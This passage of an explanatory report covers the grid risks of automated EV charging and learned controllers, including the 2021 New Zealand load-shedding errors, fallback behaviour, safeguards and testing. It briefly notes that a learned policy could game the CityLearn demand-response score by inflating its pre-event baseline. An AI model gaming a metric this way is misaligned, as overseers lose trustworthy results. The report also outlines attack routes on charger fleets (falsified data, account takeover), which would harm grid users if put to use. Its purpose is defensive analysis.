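The worst effects were in Hamilton. The local network, WEL, had used all of its ripple control by 18:00, so it cut off 1,372 homes to meet the 1% order. After receiving its faulty limit, it cut off another 16,379 for 32 to 72 minutes. Transpower later corrected the errors and ran the tool again, and the new limit was higher than WEL's demand had been before the cuts began. The faulty limit therefore accounts for nearly half of all the homes that lost power.

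Several mistakes caused these numbers. The tool relied on historical data that IT staff had to load by hand, and nobody had done so since 2017. Staff discovered this earlier in 2021 and ran a new script, but the script contained errors, the data didn't load, and nobody checked.

Then, on the night, control room staff noticed that industrial customers were distorting the results and took some of them off the list of recipients, but the tool kept their demand in the total. Suppose three networks and a factory use 100 MW each and must cut 40 MW between them. Each should cut 10 MW. If the factory is removed from the list but stays in the total, each network has to cut 13.3 MW, and the output does not show why.

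Transpower also had no live view of how much hot-water load each network could still switch off, so its staff could only phone and ask. MBIE estimates that 112 MW of ripple control remained unused, more than the 71 MW Transpower needed or the 80 MW that networks saved by cutting off homes. MBIE's larger estimate of a 178 MW surplus is less reliable, because it counts the natural evening fall in demand as ripple control.

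The official accounts differ on the underlying cause. RNZ's *Transpower apologises over August blackouts* reports that a review commissioned by Transpower blamed a shortage of generation. The Electricity Authority's *9 August 2021 demand management event* (2022), the regulator's final report, rejects that explanation and accepts that the disconnections were avoidable. MBIE also blamed a rule requiring Transpower to share disconnections fairly among networks. The regulator replied that the rule didn't apply, because Transpower had ordered lower demand rather than disconnection. The accounts of the shortage can be reconciled. Transpower was short of reserves and needed some reduction in demand, but poor information and a faulty tool turned a manageable reduction into power cuts.

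### What carries over to learned controllers

Old data can cause errors in a learned controller, as they did in Transpower's tool. A forecasting model that receives last month's consumption instead of today's will usually return a plausible number without any error message. A controller may run on old data for months before its designers notice, because last month's pattern is often close enough to the current one on ordinary days.

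Another problem is that such tools are rarely used in wide emergencies. Transpower had used the tool about a dozen times in the previous year, but only for local events. August 2021 was the first time it used the tool in a wider emergency outside staff training. A learned policy trained mostly on ordinary days has a similar weakness, because its choices in an emergency rest on very few examples. The staff supervising it may be just as inexperienced. Transpower warns that flexible devices could make emergencies rarer, so that institutional memory fades and newcomers get little practice in handling them. It rehearsed a similar shortage with the industry in May 2022, according to its *Response to 9 August 2021 Grid Emergency*.

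Staff also had no quick way to check the tool's output. Their instructions included a step to "sanity check results" but no guidance on what to look for. When Transpower updated related software, it tested whether the tool still produced results, but not whether they were correct. A simple comparison would have exposed the problem, since a 36% cut for one network is suspicious when the country needs 1%, and so is a limit higher than a network can physically reach. These checks don't require understanding how the software works, so they would be just as useful for a neural network with thousands of parameters.

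People caught some of the errors. Wellington Electricity and Unison queried their limits by phone, and Transpower told them to hold off. Their limits would have required cuts of 227 MW, more than three times the original request to the whole country. But Transpower didn't tell every network to hold off, so some were disconnecting customers while others were turning hot water back on. A car charger will carry out a bad command from an aggregator. Full automation would have removed the phone calls that kept the New Zealand error from doing more damage.

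### When an aggregator loses contact with its fleet

Grid operators plan for contingencies, which are sudden failures such as the loss of a power station or transmission line. In the second REV report for National Grid ESO, Sygensys argues that operators should also plan for "digital contingencies", such as the failure of an internet provider or an aggregator's computer system. Such a failure could change demand by more than the loss of a power station changes supply, even when all power lines and generators are still working.

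The danger comes mostly from what chargers do when they stop receiving instructions. Sygensys reports that most designs at the time returned to unmanaged charging and tried to fill the battery. If an aggregator is holding back 200,000 cars at the evening peak and they all start charging at 7 kW, demand rises by 1.4 GW, as much as the largest loss NESO prepares for. Half as many cars would have the same effect if they had been feeding power into the grid. If only one car in eight started charging, as in the earlier estimate for an ordinary evening, the same rise would take 1.6 million cars. The real share would probably be higher, because the aggregator's delays would leave more cars waiting to charge.

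Britain may not have an aggregator that large yet, but if flexible demand reaches 10 GW by 2030, as projected, a company controlling a seventh of it would have more than 1.4 GW. The comparison is rough, because the capacity an aggregator can shift isn't the same as the demand that would return if its system failed. Sygensys makes an engineering argument about digital contingencies and doesn't estimate how often they would occur.

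The effect would also depend on how quickly the chargers detected the failure. If their connections all timed out after exactly five minutes, they could start together. If their random delay still applied and spread the starts over ten minutes, the 1.4 GW of demand would arrive at 140 MW a minute, which is slower than Britain's steepest morning rise. When the connection returned, the aggregator's software might again stop all the cars from charging, and the grid would have to absorb a sudden fall in demand.

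A failure can also make chargers stop. Sygensys tested one combination of car, charger, communication hub and broadband router. Charging stopped when the power was interrupted for a tenth of a second, and when the voltage was more than 12% above or below normal for over five seconds. In each case, someone had to reset the equipment by hand. Sygensys warns that this was a single test and that other equipment could behave very differently. If about 143,000 chargers stopped together, demand would fall by 1,000 MW. In 2022, Sygensys gave this as a plausible figure for the largest sudden loss of demand.

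### What past failures show

Large internet services fail often enough to make grid disturbances caused by software failures plausible. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's system for managing internet addresses disrupted cloud services around the world for much of the day. On 18 November 2025, a database change at the internet company Cloudflare doubled the size of a file used by its machine-learning system for detecting automated web traffic. Cloudflare's systems distributed the file across its network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that read it. Neither outage is known to have caused a jump in electricity demand, but the Cloudflare outage shows how one bad input to a learned system can cause failures worldwide before anyone has checked it.

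Failures involving household energy devices have been smaller. Sygensys cites a faulty update in 2016 that drained the batteries of Nest thermostats and left some homes without heating. In August 2025, a fault at the aggregator OVO removed 725 customers from the CrowdFlex trial. Those customers would have provided only about 0.1 MW if they had responded at the level measured for the dispatched control group in turn-up events.

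Better evidence of the danger to grids comes from small generators. In May 2021, a failed part at a gas-fired power station in Texas caused a fault. Protective equipment cleared it within a twentieth of a second, but solar plants up to 200 miles away cut their output by more than 1,100 MW. Their control and protection systems had reacted to the same disturbance, without any attack or communications failure. This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many devices fail or operate incorrectly together.

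Rules can also create a common-mode failure. Germany once required solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, to switch off when frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was sensible for a few installations, but once there were gigawatts of them, the rule could have instantly removed more generation than the continental grid's fastest reserves could replace. Sygensys found a similar problem in a draft British rule for storage. A programmer could have complied by making every charger stop at 49.5 Hz and every two-way charger feed power to the grid at its full rate at 49 Hz, which might have produced two jumps of over 10 GW.

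Mistakes in the settings of installed equipment take years to correct. In Britain's power cut of August 2019, about 500 MW of small generators disconnected because their protection settings were too sensitive. By 2022, a programme to change such settings had paid £29 million to owners at 8,845 sites. Remote updates should make chargers cheaper to correct, but they also allow a company to send the same mistake to all its chargers in one night.

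When a fleet runs one learned policy, every copy will make the same error in the same situation, which is known as a common-mode failure. Adding a second aggregator with different software reduces this risk only if the two don't share a weather forecast, a cloud provider or a price feed. Harrison, Frerk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rebooting the system* that interacting algorithms could set off cascades, and that risks build up where organisations' responsibilities overlap or leave gaps. Their report, published with the IT company CGI, argues for better coordination but offers little evidence of how likely such cascades are.

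### Why returning loads make a blackout harder to end

After a blackout, operators start a few power stations and reconnect demand in blocks. Each block has to be small enough for the running generators to supply, because a sudden excess of demand could pull the frequency down and cause another blackout. Operators therefore need to know how much demand will come back when they close a switch.

Restoring power after an outage becomes harder as more demand is controlled automatically. Load is usually higher after an outage than before it, because houses have cooled, water tanks need heating and cars have missed hours of charging. Engineers call this cold load pick-up. On the example street from earlier, all 30 cars might start charging at once after a long outage, instead of the usual four or so, and draw 210 kW on top of the heating. According to the second REV report, cold load pick-up is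 expected to become substantially larger and longer than operators have traditionally assumed.

The load may also return in stages. In the equipment that Sygensys tested, the communication hub took about 20 seconds to restart and the broadband router about 150 seconds, so remote control was unavailable for nearly three minutes. An operator might reconnect a district, see a modest load and move on to the next before the first district's chargers start a few minutes later. Other chargers might do nothing until someone resets them. Voltage and frequency also vary more during restoration, which can trip chargers that have just restarted.

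After a blackout, local generation comes back more slowly than demand. British rules require small generators, including cars that feed power to the grid, to stay disconnected for at least 20 seconds after conditions return to normal. Software that has to restart can take much longer, and Sygensys warns that some two-way chargers may draw power while they wait for a connection. A district that supplied much of its own electricity before the blackout could therefore draw heavily from the grid when power returns.

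Restoration orders can go wrong even when people give them over the phone. At 20:20 on the night of the New Zealand power cuts, Transpower allowed each network to increase its load by 5%. WEL had cut off so many homes that 5% of its remaining load wasn't enough to reconnect them all. For a short time, some of its customers still had no electricity while hot water cylinders were heating again elsewhere. Transpower soon ordered networks to restore everything except hot water instead, with WEL reconnecting 20 MW every five minutes.

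An aggregator could stage the return much more precisely. It could keep every car from charging at first, then let a few thousand start at a time as power stations came online. But this requires working broadband or mobile networks, the aggregator's servers and the chargers' communication equipment, all of which need electricity. The software that manages congestion on local power networks might be unavailable for the same reason.

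A learned policy may not help much when power returns after a blackout unless its training included blackouts. Every car would be behind schedule, with many drivers due to leave in the morning. If the policy's reward penalises undelivered energy, as in the earlier charging example, it would probably charge all of them as fast as possible.

### How attackers could use flexible loads

An attacker could cause many of the same problems deliberately. They could supply false data, such as a wrong price or meter reading, so that a correctly working controller takes harmful actions. They could also take over an account authorised to control a fleet, or hijack the devices themselves through weaknesses in their software. British regulations already set security requirements for chargers, but a single weakness can affect every device of the same model.

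Falsified data are a particular concern for learned controllers because they use many inputs whose influence is hard to trace. A controller cannot directly distinguish a falsified reading from a stale or faulty one. If several aggregators use the same forecast, falsifying it could also cause herding, in which their loads shift together, without anyone breaking into their systems. Taking over an aggregator's account may be more dangerous because the attacker's commands would look legitimate to every charger.

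Researchers disagree about how much damage hijacked devices could do. In 2018, Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor argued in *BlackIoT* that attackers could cause large blackouts by switching many internet-connected air conditioners and heaters at the same time. In their simulation of the Polish grid, a 1% rise in demand overloaded lines one after another until 86% of the load had lost power. They estimated that about 210,000 air conditioners could produce that rise.

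Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a North American grid with more than 5,000 buses and modelled its protective equipment in detail. Attacks could split the grid into separate parts or force it to disconnect some customers, but in a wide range of cases the protective equipment prevented a complete blackout. Their simulation differs from the earlier one mainly in how the grid responds after the first overload. Automatically disconnecting some districts can stop a fall in frequency before it spreads, so a model that leaves out such defences will overestimate the final damage.

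However, a successful defence can still cut off many people. The first stage of New Zealand's automatic disconnection removes 16% of demand. At the record peak, that would have been about 1,150 MW, 14 times as much as its networks saved by cutting off homes that night. The 2019 reply is therefore a reason to think a nationwide collapse from hijacked devices is less likely, but a much weaker reason to discount smaller power cuts.

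Later work has somewhat weakened the 2019 paper's reply. In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Tohid Shekari, Alvaro Cardenas and Raheem Beyah found that attackers who know the condition of the grid could do considerably more harm than those who switch devices at random places and times. Two-way charging could also weaken the protection that the 2019 result depends on, because disconnecting a district relieves the grid less if the district's cars were feeding power into it.

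All three papers rely on simulations. A real attack on 29 December 2025 affected about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, reported that the farms lost contact with the distribution operator but continued to generate electricity. It also judged that losing all of them would not have destabilised the Polish grid. That finding covers only a limited group of generators, and an attacker with access to a large aggregator's account could control far more power.

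## What limits should hold whatever the controller does?

A hijacked account, a flawed update and a badly trained policy can all send a charger the same harmful command. A safeguard against all three has to work even when the controller's data and decisions are wrong, and the controller must not be able to switch it off. The projections and shields described earlier only partly meet these requirements, because they often rely on the same measurements as the policy they check. Independent safeguards are mostly fixed rules and ordinary electronics, and much of the operating experience with them comes from rooftop solar rather than electric vehicles.

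### Protection inside the charger

A controller can only request a power level. The electronics in the charger and the car switch off if voltage or current leaves a set range. This protects the equipment, but the grid also needs chargers to keep running through a brief disturbance or restart quickly after it, which engineers call ride-through.

Sygensys notes that even faults British planners prepare for can leave transmission voltage up to 12% lower or 6% higher for some time. The charging setup from its earlier test stopped after five seconds at more than 12% below normal voltage, but it rode through a 40% dip lasting four seconds. Whether a charger rides through a dip therefore depends on its timer settings as well as on the depth of the dip.

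It would also be safer for chargers to disconnect before small generators when voltage is low, and after them when voltage is high. Current settings can do the reverse. If voltage falls to 80% of normal, British rules make small generators, including cars that feed the grid, disconnect after 2.5 seconds. Common chargers may keep drawing power down to 70%, and some down to 40%, so the grid can lose supply before demand. Chargers may also switch off when voltage rises above 110% of normal, while small generators stay on until 114%. Losing the chargers pushes voltage up further, which can trip more of them.

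enX's *EV Technical Standards for Grid Operation* (2023), a consultancy study for the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), found few common ride-through requirements for one-way chargers. enX didn't expect these chargers to be more fragile than other electronic loads, and rated the risk of disconnection during voltage disturbances as low to medium for 2030. It rated the risk from lost communications as very high.

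### When the connection drops

The fallback is the simple behaviour a device switches to when it loses its controller or connection. Chargers that fall back to charging immediately can cause the surge described earlier, while those that wait for instructions can leave cars empty and only postpone the surge. A two-way charger might keep feeding the grid until the battery is flat, or stop immediately and cut off that supply. Some failures may go unnoticed for a long time because the only sign is a higher bill.

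A safer charger would store its latest approved schedule and keep following it if the connection failed, so that its charging would not change at that moment. If the connection were still down when the schedule ended, the charger would wait a random time and then charge slowly. At 2 kW each, the 200,000 cars in the earlier example would draw 400 MW instead of 1.4 GW. A car that needs 14 kWh would take seven hours to charge, which still fits within the thirteen hours it is parked at home overnight.

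South Australia uses a fallback of this kind for rooftop solar. Sites that lose contact with the network operator's server should limit their exports to 1.5 kW per phase. During an emergency on 15 February 2024, 104 of 889 correctly installed sites did so, according to AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025). Another 124 showed no clear response to either the command or the loss of contact, so a fallback also needs testing.

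### Caps on power and its rate of change

A cap on each charger's power limits how much harm a fleet can do. A cap on the fleet's rate of change gives people time to intervene. If the grid can tolerate an unplanned change of $L$ megawatts, and staff need $T$ minutes to notice and stop it, the fleet's rate $r$ must satisfy

$$r \le \frac{L}{T}$$

Suppose the fleet's load may change by at most 300 MW before staff can stop it, and they need five minutes to do so. The load may then change by at most 60 MW a minute, so 200,000 chargers would take about 23 minutes to reach 1.4 GW. With only the default random delay of up to ten minutes, they would add 700 MW in the five minutes staff need.

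If the aggregator's own software enforces this cap, a fault in that software can remove it. A cap inside each charger is more independent, but a charger has no information about the size of its fleet, so regulators would have to set the cap for the largest fleet the charger might join. The cap also needs an exception for frequency response. Chargers could stop quickly when they measure a low grid frequency themselves, as long as they restart slowly.

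### Germany's guaranteed minimum

Since 1 January 2024, German distribution operators have been able to reduce, or "dim", the power of new heat pumps, air conditioners, home batteries and car chargers when the local network is overloaded. The German Energy Agency's factsheet *Netzorientierte Steuerung ermöglicht den weiteren Zubau von Wärmepumpen und Ladestationen* (2024) explains that the device keeps a guaranteed minimum power and can continue to run. The rule exists because these devices tend to draw high power at the same time, according to *FAQ § 14a EnWG* (2025), a guide from the local utility Stadtwerke Bamberg.

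The rule applies to private chargers and the other devices above 4.2 kW, according to Ohra Energie's *Steuerbare Verbrauchseinrichtungen (nach § 14a EnWG)*. Operators can no longer refuse to connect these devices for lack of capacity (Corrently, *Die Neuregelung des §14a EnWG*), and owners get lower network fees.

If each car is guaranteed at least 4.2 kW, dimming 30 chargers from 7 kW to that minimum would cut their load from 210 to 126 kW. A 14 kWh charge would take three hours and 20 minutes instead of two hours, which hardly matters overnight. But if the transformer had only 105 kW to spare, it would be overloaded even with every car dimmed. The guaranteed minimum protects drivers but means that dimming cannot always prevent an overload, so the operator still has to strengthen the network as more cars connect.

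The rule came before the equipment needed to carry it out. Dimming requires a smart meter and a control box, and Stadtwerke Bamberg's *FAQ § 14a EnWG* (2024) gave 2026 as the earliest expected date for the box. The regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, had told operators to draft common recommendations for the interfaces, but Fraunhofer CINES (2025) still considered it unresolved how the signals should reach devices and which estimates of network load operators may use. Operators will dim too late if their estimates are too low and slow charging unnecessarily if they are too high.

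As of April 2026, the network operator Badenova Netze (2026) was still using interim recommendations while it waited for technical standards. Bundesnetzagentur's *Rundschreiben 4 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator had threatened two operators with penalties over delayed fee reductions. Both sources concern the system's introduction and give little evidence of how well dimming protects a transformer.

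*Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung*, from the German standards body VDE FNN, argues that all such measures should take effect where the house connects to the grid. That would match the physical problem better, since the cable carries the household's total load. A home with spare solar power could also charge its car faster without drawing more from the grid.

### Australia's changing limits and emergency backstop

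Australia has the opposite problem on sunny days, when rooftop solar can leave so little demand for grid-scale generation that AEMO struggles to keep the grid secure. On 31 August 2026, rooftop solar reduced that demand in South Australia to 2 MW, according to pv magazine's *Rooftop solar meets 99.9% of South Australia electricity demand* (2026).

In everyday operation, South Australia's distribution operator, SA Power Networks, gives new solar sites flexible export limits, which it can change over the internet as conditions change. A low static limit is simpler. The Victoria Government Gazette's *Ministerial Order Specifying Licence Condition 2025* (2025) defines it as a reduced cap that applies "at all times of day and in all network operating conditions". The communication standard for flexible limits can also carry import limits, so the same method could restrict car charging.

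The emergency backstop goes further by reducing solar output when AEMO has exhausted other options. In Victoria, new, upgraded and replacement rooftop systems have had to support it since October 2024, according to the Victorian Government's *Emergency backstop industry guide*. South Australia first used its version briefly in March 2021. AEMO's *Managing Minimum System Load (MSL)* describes two later emergencies:

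- In November 2022, a storm cut most of South Australia off from the national grid. SA Power Networks curtailed solar on six days, for four to nine hours a day and by up to about 410 MW.
- In February 2024, transmission damage left the state at risk of separation. AEMO ordered the network to keep demand above 301 MW, and the network curtailed 51 MW of solar. Only 5 MW of this came from small systems.

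AEMO's measurements show that such a safeguard can fall well short of its nominal size. Even two to three years after a backstop's introduction, installers had typically set up only 70–80% of the required sites correctly, and 70–85% of those sites responded in large activations, so about 50–68% of the required sites can be expected to work. A network that needs 100 MW may therefore have to enrol 150–200 MW. Equipment from four manufacturers also responded one to three hours late, and some devices took up to six hours.

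Restoring service after curtailment is a separate problem. After a South Australian test in August 2024, 26 of about 28,000 curtailed sites took more than a month to export again, and six apparently still hadn't by May 2025. Queensland's curtailment system sends its signal through the power lines, which AEMO considers more robust than using the internet, but it is equally vulnerable to bad installation.

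AEMC's *Minimum system load governance and market arrangements* (2026), a consultation by the market's rule-maker, describes these low-load conditions as rare. Growth in batteries, data centres and electric transport may make them rarer still. AEMO (2026) therefore advises against committing to slow and expensive reforms until its forecasts account for this growth, but it still wants the backstop. Because the backstop would rarely be used, it is important to practise using it. pv magazine's *Australian grid operator announces curtailment drill for rooftop PV* (2026) reported that a drill planned for 25 August would affect about 100,000 customers.

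### How smart loads weaken older defences

When supply is short, operators can lower the voltage slightly so that appliances draw less power. A simple model of the effect is

$$P(V) = P_0\left(\frac{V}{V_0}\right)^a$$

where $P_0$ is the power drawn at normal voltage $V_0$. The exponent $a$ is 2 for a simple electric heater, 1 for a device that holds its current constant and 0 for one that holds its power constant. Britain's grid rules assume that a 2% voltage cut reduces demand by 1.5%, which corresponds to an average $a$ of about 0.75. At a 60 GW peak, that saves 900 MW.

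Sygensys measured a charger that held its power roughly constant down to 208 volts, about 10% below normal. If such chargers made up 10 GW of the peak and everything else behaved as before, the same voltage cut would save only 750 MW. Local cables would also run hotter, because at 5% below normal voltage a constant-power charger draws about 5% more current, which produces about 11% more heat in the wires.

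When grid frequency falls, many motors slow down and use less power. According to AEMO figures cited by Sygensys, a 1% drop in frequency used to cut Australian demand by 1.5% but now cuts it by 0.5%. The operator has to buy more fast response to make up the difference.

Cars that export power to the grid weaken low frequency demand disconnection, the last resort in a shortage, which in Britain starts below 48.8 Hz. Suppose a district consumes 10 MW while its cars feed in 4 MW. Disconnecting it relieves the rest of the grid of only 6 MW. If the cars feed in 12 MW, the district is exporting 2 MW and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. Sygensys reports that disconnection has already increased demand in some countries with a lot of rooftop solar. Operators therefore need live measurements of which way power is flowing. It would also help if chargers stopped automatically before frequency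 fell far enough to trigger disconnection.

Grids need other measures when there is too much solar power. South Australia has twice raised voltage on purpose to make solar systems switch off. If nearby chargers also switched off at high voltage, the grid would lose demand it needed. In *Minimum system load events*, the Victorian network company United Energy lists raising voltage among its measures, along with switching on hot water systems remotely. Its last resort is to cut off customers in rotation for one to two hours, starting with lines that carry a lot of solar power.

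### What people can supervise

The useful role for people depends on how much time they have.

| Time available | What operators can do | What must already be automatic |
|---|---|---|
| About a second | Nothing during the event | Device protection and frequency response |
| Minutes | Limit or suspend an aggregator, or activate a backstop | Caps on power and its rate of change |
| Hours | Approve, change or reject a charging plan | Checks of the plan against known limits |

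Britain's fastest frequency services require full delivery within about a second, so a person asked to approve each response would either delay it until it was useless or approve it without checking. People can instead approve the settings beforehand and review the results afterwards.

After a serious disturbance, AEMO must return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes. It would like a backstop to deliver most of its response within 15 minutes, leaving the other 15 for control room staff to collect information and make decisions, but it considers 60 minutes a practical initial target. Equipment that responds three hours late is useless for this purpose. AEMO can forecast some events, but others may require networks to act immediately, according to Powercor's *Minimum system load events*.

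The rules must also define exactly what happens when the operator suspends an aggregator. If the operator just cuts the aggregator's link to its cars, they may all start charging by default. It would be safer to hold the fleet at its current power or lower its limit, and then hand over control gradually. The operator needs the legal authority to order this and a way to reach the chargers that doesn't pass through the faulty software.

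To judge a plan or notice a fault, operators need to know how much power each fleet is drawing in each district, how much it can raise or lower that draw, and what is planned for the coming hours. They also need to know the manufacturer and software version of the equipment. In 2022, the second REV report for National Grid ESO found few or no obligations on companies to provide such data, and warned that a malfunction in one manufacturer's chargers would be impossible to diagnose. After a disturbance in Queensland in May 2021, AEMO had to buy anonymised data on 24,257 solar systems to find out how they had responded.

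Several parties may control the same car's charging. Sygensys lists the owner (at the charger or through the manufacturer's app), a home energy manager, an aggregator and the distribution operator. Without a fixed order of priority, a home energy manager following its normal rules could cancel an emergency command.

### When drivers and householders override

An override lets a driver account for plans the controller has no data on, such as an early departure or an urgent trip. It also protects the driver when a fault at the aggregator stops the car from charging. In a large fleet, ordinary overrides are easy to plan for. If each of 10,000 waiting cars has an independent 5% chance of an override, the aggregator loses about 3.5 MW of a 70 MW reduction, with a typical variation of only 0.15 MW.

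Overrides become a problem when they have a common cause. If a storm warning led 40% of those drivers to start charging, the loss would be 28 MW, just when the grid might be under strain. Sygensys expects a similar rush after a power cut, when households want heat and a charged car. Both are plausible scenarios, not measured events.

A sensible design would let the driver overrule the aggregator's schedule but not the transformer's limit. The charger should report each override at once so that the aggregator can reduce the flexibility it offers. Customers also need to understand what they have agreed to. Sygensys cites press reports of Texans who had joined an energy-saving plan without realising that a company could raise their thermostat settings remotely. Customers who feel tricked may leave, and the aggregator would then lose their flexibility.

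### The price of caution

A limit on sudden steps in load affects some services more than others. enX estimates that fully preventing these steps could require a ramp or delay of about five minutes, and warns that this could keep flexible loads out of the wholesale market, which AEMO dispatches every five minutes. A load that ramps up steadily over one five-minute interval uses only half the energy it would have used by starting at once. Over a half-hour interval, as used in Britain, the same ramp reduces energy use by about 8%, and for overnight charging the reduction is negligible.

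A less obvious drawback of fixed power caps is that they can limit how much charging moves into the cheapest hours. Suppose the 30-car street can spare 60 kW for four hours in the evening and 180 kW for the following eight, and the cars need 420 kWh. A fixed 60 kW cap could deliver 720 kWh over the twelve hours, so every car could still be full by morning if drivers stayed long enough. But in the two cheapest hours of the night, the street could absorb only 120 kWh instead of 360, so the grid would lose two-thirds of the demand it could have moved into those hours.

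A changing limit recovers most of that flexibility but depends on good data and a working connection. The fixed cap of 2 kW per car can then serve as the fallback. If the connection works nearly all the time, the cap restricts charging on the street only during the few hours when the connection is down.

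## How should a controller be tested before it runs real equipment?

Fixed limits contain the damage a bad controller can do, but drivers may still find their cars empty, and the limits may not work as installed. An aggregator therefore has to test the controller together with its safeguards, starting in simulation, where mistakes do no harm. Simulation alone isn't enough. In the Darmstadt factory, the learned policy beat the plant's ordinary rules in the simulator but not on the real equipment.

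The table sets out one sequence of tests. Its pass criteria are examples, not an existing standard.

| Stage | Failures it can reveal | Example of a pass criterion | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Badly chosen rewards, overloads, herding | No overload in the stress tests, and better results than a simple rule | The policy exploits an error in the simulator |
| Replay of past data | Forecast errors, gaps in data, wrong units | Forecast errors no larger than in development | The result depends on guesses about customers or prices |
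| Real equipment on a simulated grid | Delays, tripping, failed restarts | Every device recovers without a manual reset | A device behaves differently from its model |
| Running in parallel | Late data, crashes, forbidden commands | 30 nights without a missing or forbidden command | Nobody can explain a large difference from the present controller |
| Capped release | Customers' reactions, installation faults | Response within 10% of forecast, and no more undercharged cars than in a control group | The fleet breaks a limit, or overrides increase |
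| Full control | Rare events and slow changes | Monitored values stay within their normal range | A new software version, tariff or type of device |

Simulation and hardware tests are established practice in power engineering. Software companies commonly run new versions alongside old ones and release them in stages, but none of the field trials described earlier reports doing both with a learned charging policy.

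### What the simulators leave out

CityLearn simulates groups of buildings with heat pumps, batteries, solar panels and electric cars. Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2024) explain in *CityLearn v2* that their version has no grid model, so a building can draw unlimited power except during a simulated outage. A controller could start every charger on a street at once in the simulation without overloading anything. They also warn that some inputs, such as solar radiation and departure times, are costly or hard to obtain in practice. They recommend the software for quick comparisons between controllers rather than for calculating exact costs.

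*CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) adds power limits for each building and each electrical phase, and repeatable faults, including missing readings, biased forecasts and lost commands. The team had met these faults while preparing controllers for a real energy community. The simulator now records both the action a controller requested and the action the equipment carried out, so testers can spot a policy that keeps requesting 70 kW and stays at 45 kW only because the limit cuts it. However, communities simulated side by side remain electrically independent, so the simulator can't test whether they would overload a shared transformer.

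The new version also has a weakness in how it scores demand response. By default, it compares a community's power during an event with its average over the hour before. Suppose a community normally draws 50 kW and receives a request to cut 20 kW. If it draws 70 kW in the hour before the event and then returns to 50 kW, it gets full credit without helping the grid. A learner that can predict the requests might learn to do this, so testers should also run the same day without the request and compare the two runs.

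*ACN-Sim* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the hardware. It draws on more than 66,000 real charging sessions and models practical details such as the minimum charging current. Under a common standard, a charger can offer a car either no current or at least 6 amps. If 20 cars share 100 amps, a controller can't give each of them 5 amps, so it has to pause at least four cars and give the others 6 amps.

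The simulator assumes normal voltage and doesn't let cars feed power back. It can pass its results to a grid simulator, but in the 2020 version the resulting voltages don't affect the chargers. Its main advantage is that the same control code can run on a test site with 126 real chargers, which avoids errors from rewriting the software for the field.

*EV2Gym* (Orfanoudakis, Diaz-Londono and colleagues, 2024) models two-way charging, battery wear and a mix of cars based on Dutch registrations. It counts transformer overloads but doesn't calculate power flows. It creates forecasts of household load and solar output by adding random errors to the true values, so the forecasts are right on average. A test with these forecasts would not show what happens when a forecast fails to account for a holiday and is wrong in the same direction all day.

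Their results also show why every test needs a simple rule for comparison. Over 100 simulated runs with 20 public chargers, the simple rule Round-Robin missed the purchased energy profile by 57 kWh on average, and the best of six learned policies missed it by 213 kWh. The newer 600-port policy beat Round-Robin at one of its two sites, so this result doesn't hold for all learned policies.

*Towards Affordable Energy* (Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes DR-Gym, which simulates demand response from the utility's perspective. The utility offers bill credits to customers who cut demand when wholesale prices are high, and customers become less willing to do so after repeated requests. The simulator leaves out power flows and the clearing of the wholesale market, and its customer model hasn't yet been fitted to data from a specific programme.

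The customer model also appears to contain an error. In the printed formula, a larger credit makes customers slightly *less* likely to accept, and a credit of 5 cents per kWh gives about 35% acceptance instead of the reported 65%. The published code may be correct, but a policy trained on the printed formula would learn to offer the smallest credit possible.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for transmission grids, developed with several grid operators, in which a policy acts every five minutes for a month. The policy can switch lines and connections or adjust generators and batteries. On a grid with 14 substations, the best algorithm kept the grid running for 74% of the month by itself, and for 99% when combined with a rule that did nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit. In the main results for grids with 36 or 118 substations, no method kept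 the grid running for more than 29% of the month. On the 14-substation grid, a policy trained to respect overload limits violated them more severely than policies trained without those limits.

RL2Grid uses synthetic data and random line failures. Real operators must be ready for the failure of any single component, so Marchesini and colleagues want future benchmarks to test every such failure. RL2Grid also takes household demand as an input, so it is poorly suited to testing how a charging fleet behaves.

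### Replaying the past

In a replay, the controller receives recorded prices, weather and car arrivals. Replays are a good test of weather forecasts, because a forecast doesn't change the weather, but a poor test of decisions that would have changed the recorded data.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say they built a simulator because past data don't capture how customers would have reacted and adapted to different offers. Recorded imbalance prices have the same problem, because they reflect the reactions of only the companies that were active that day. In a test that replays those prices, a new 500 MW fleet could earn a shortage price again and again, even though a fleet of that size could have removed the shortage.

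Past data are more useful if the old controller made some of its choices at random. Let $a_i$ be the action it took in situation $s_i$, and $r_i$ the result. If it chose that action with probability $\mu(a_i \mid s_i)$ and the new policy would choose it with probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, the new policy's average result is approximately

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i$$

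Suppose a utility chose between a high and a low credit by tossing a coin, and the new policy always offers the high one. The new policy's results can then be estimated from the utility's records by ignoring the occasions with a low credit and counting the others twice. This works well for separate offers, but if each day contains 24 linked choices, only about one day in 17 million will match the new policy. Such calculations also cannot show the effect of a fleet much larger than any in the data.

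### Real equipment on a simulated grid

The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a computer simulates the grid's voltage and frequency in real time. In the simpler version, the computer sends these values to the real controller, whose commands operate simulated chargers. In the fuller version, an amplifier powers a physical charger at the calculated voltage, and the charger's measured current is fed back into the simulation. Engineers have long tested protective relays and solar inverters this way.

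The method can reveal delays and shutdowns that an idealised charger model leaves out, such as those that forced Sygensys to reset its test setup by hand. Testers can measure the total delay between a change in frequency and the resulting change in power, which determines whether a fleet is fast enough for frequency response. They must also measure the amplifier's delay, because it can make a stable charger look unstable.

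A laboratory can hold only a few devices, so it can't reproduce herding. It makes sense to test the most widely installed device models first, then put their measured behaviour into a simulation of the whole fleet. If a charger restarts after exactly 20 seconds, the simulation has to include that delay, since 100,000 such chargers would restart together.

### Commands that nobody carries out

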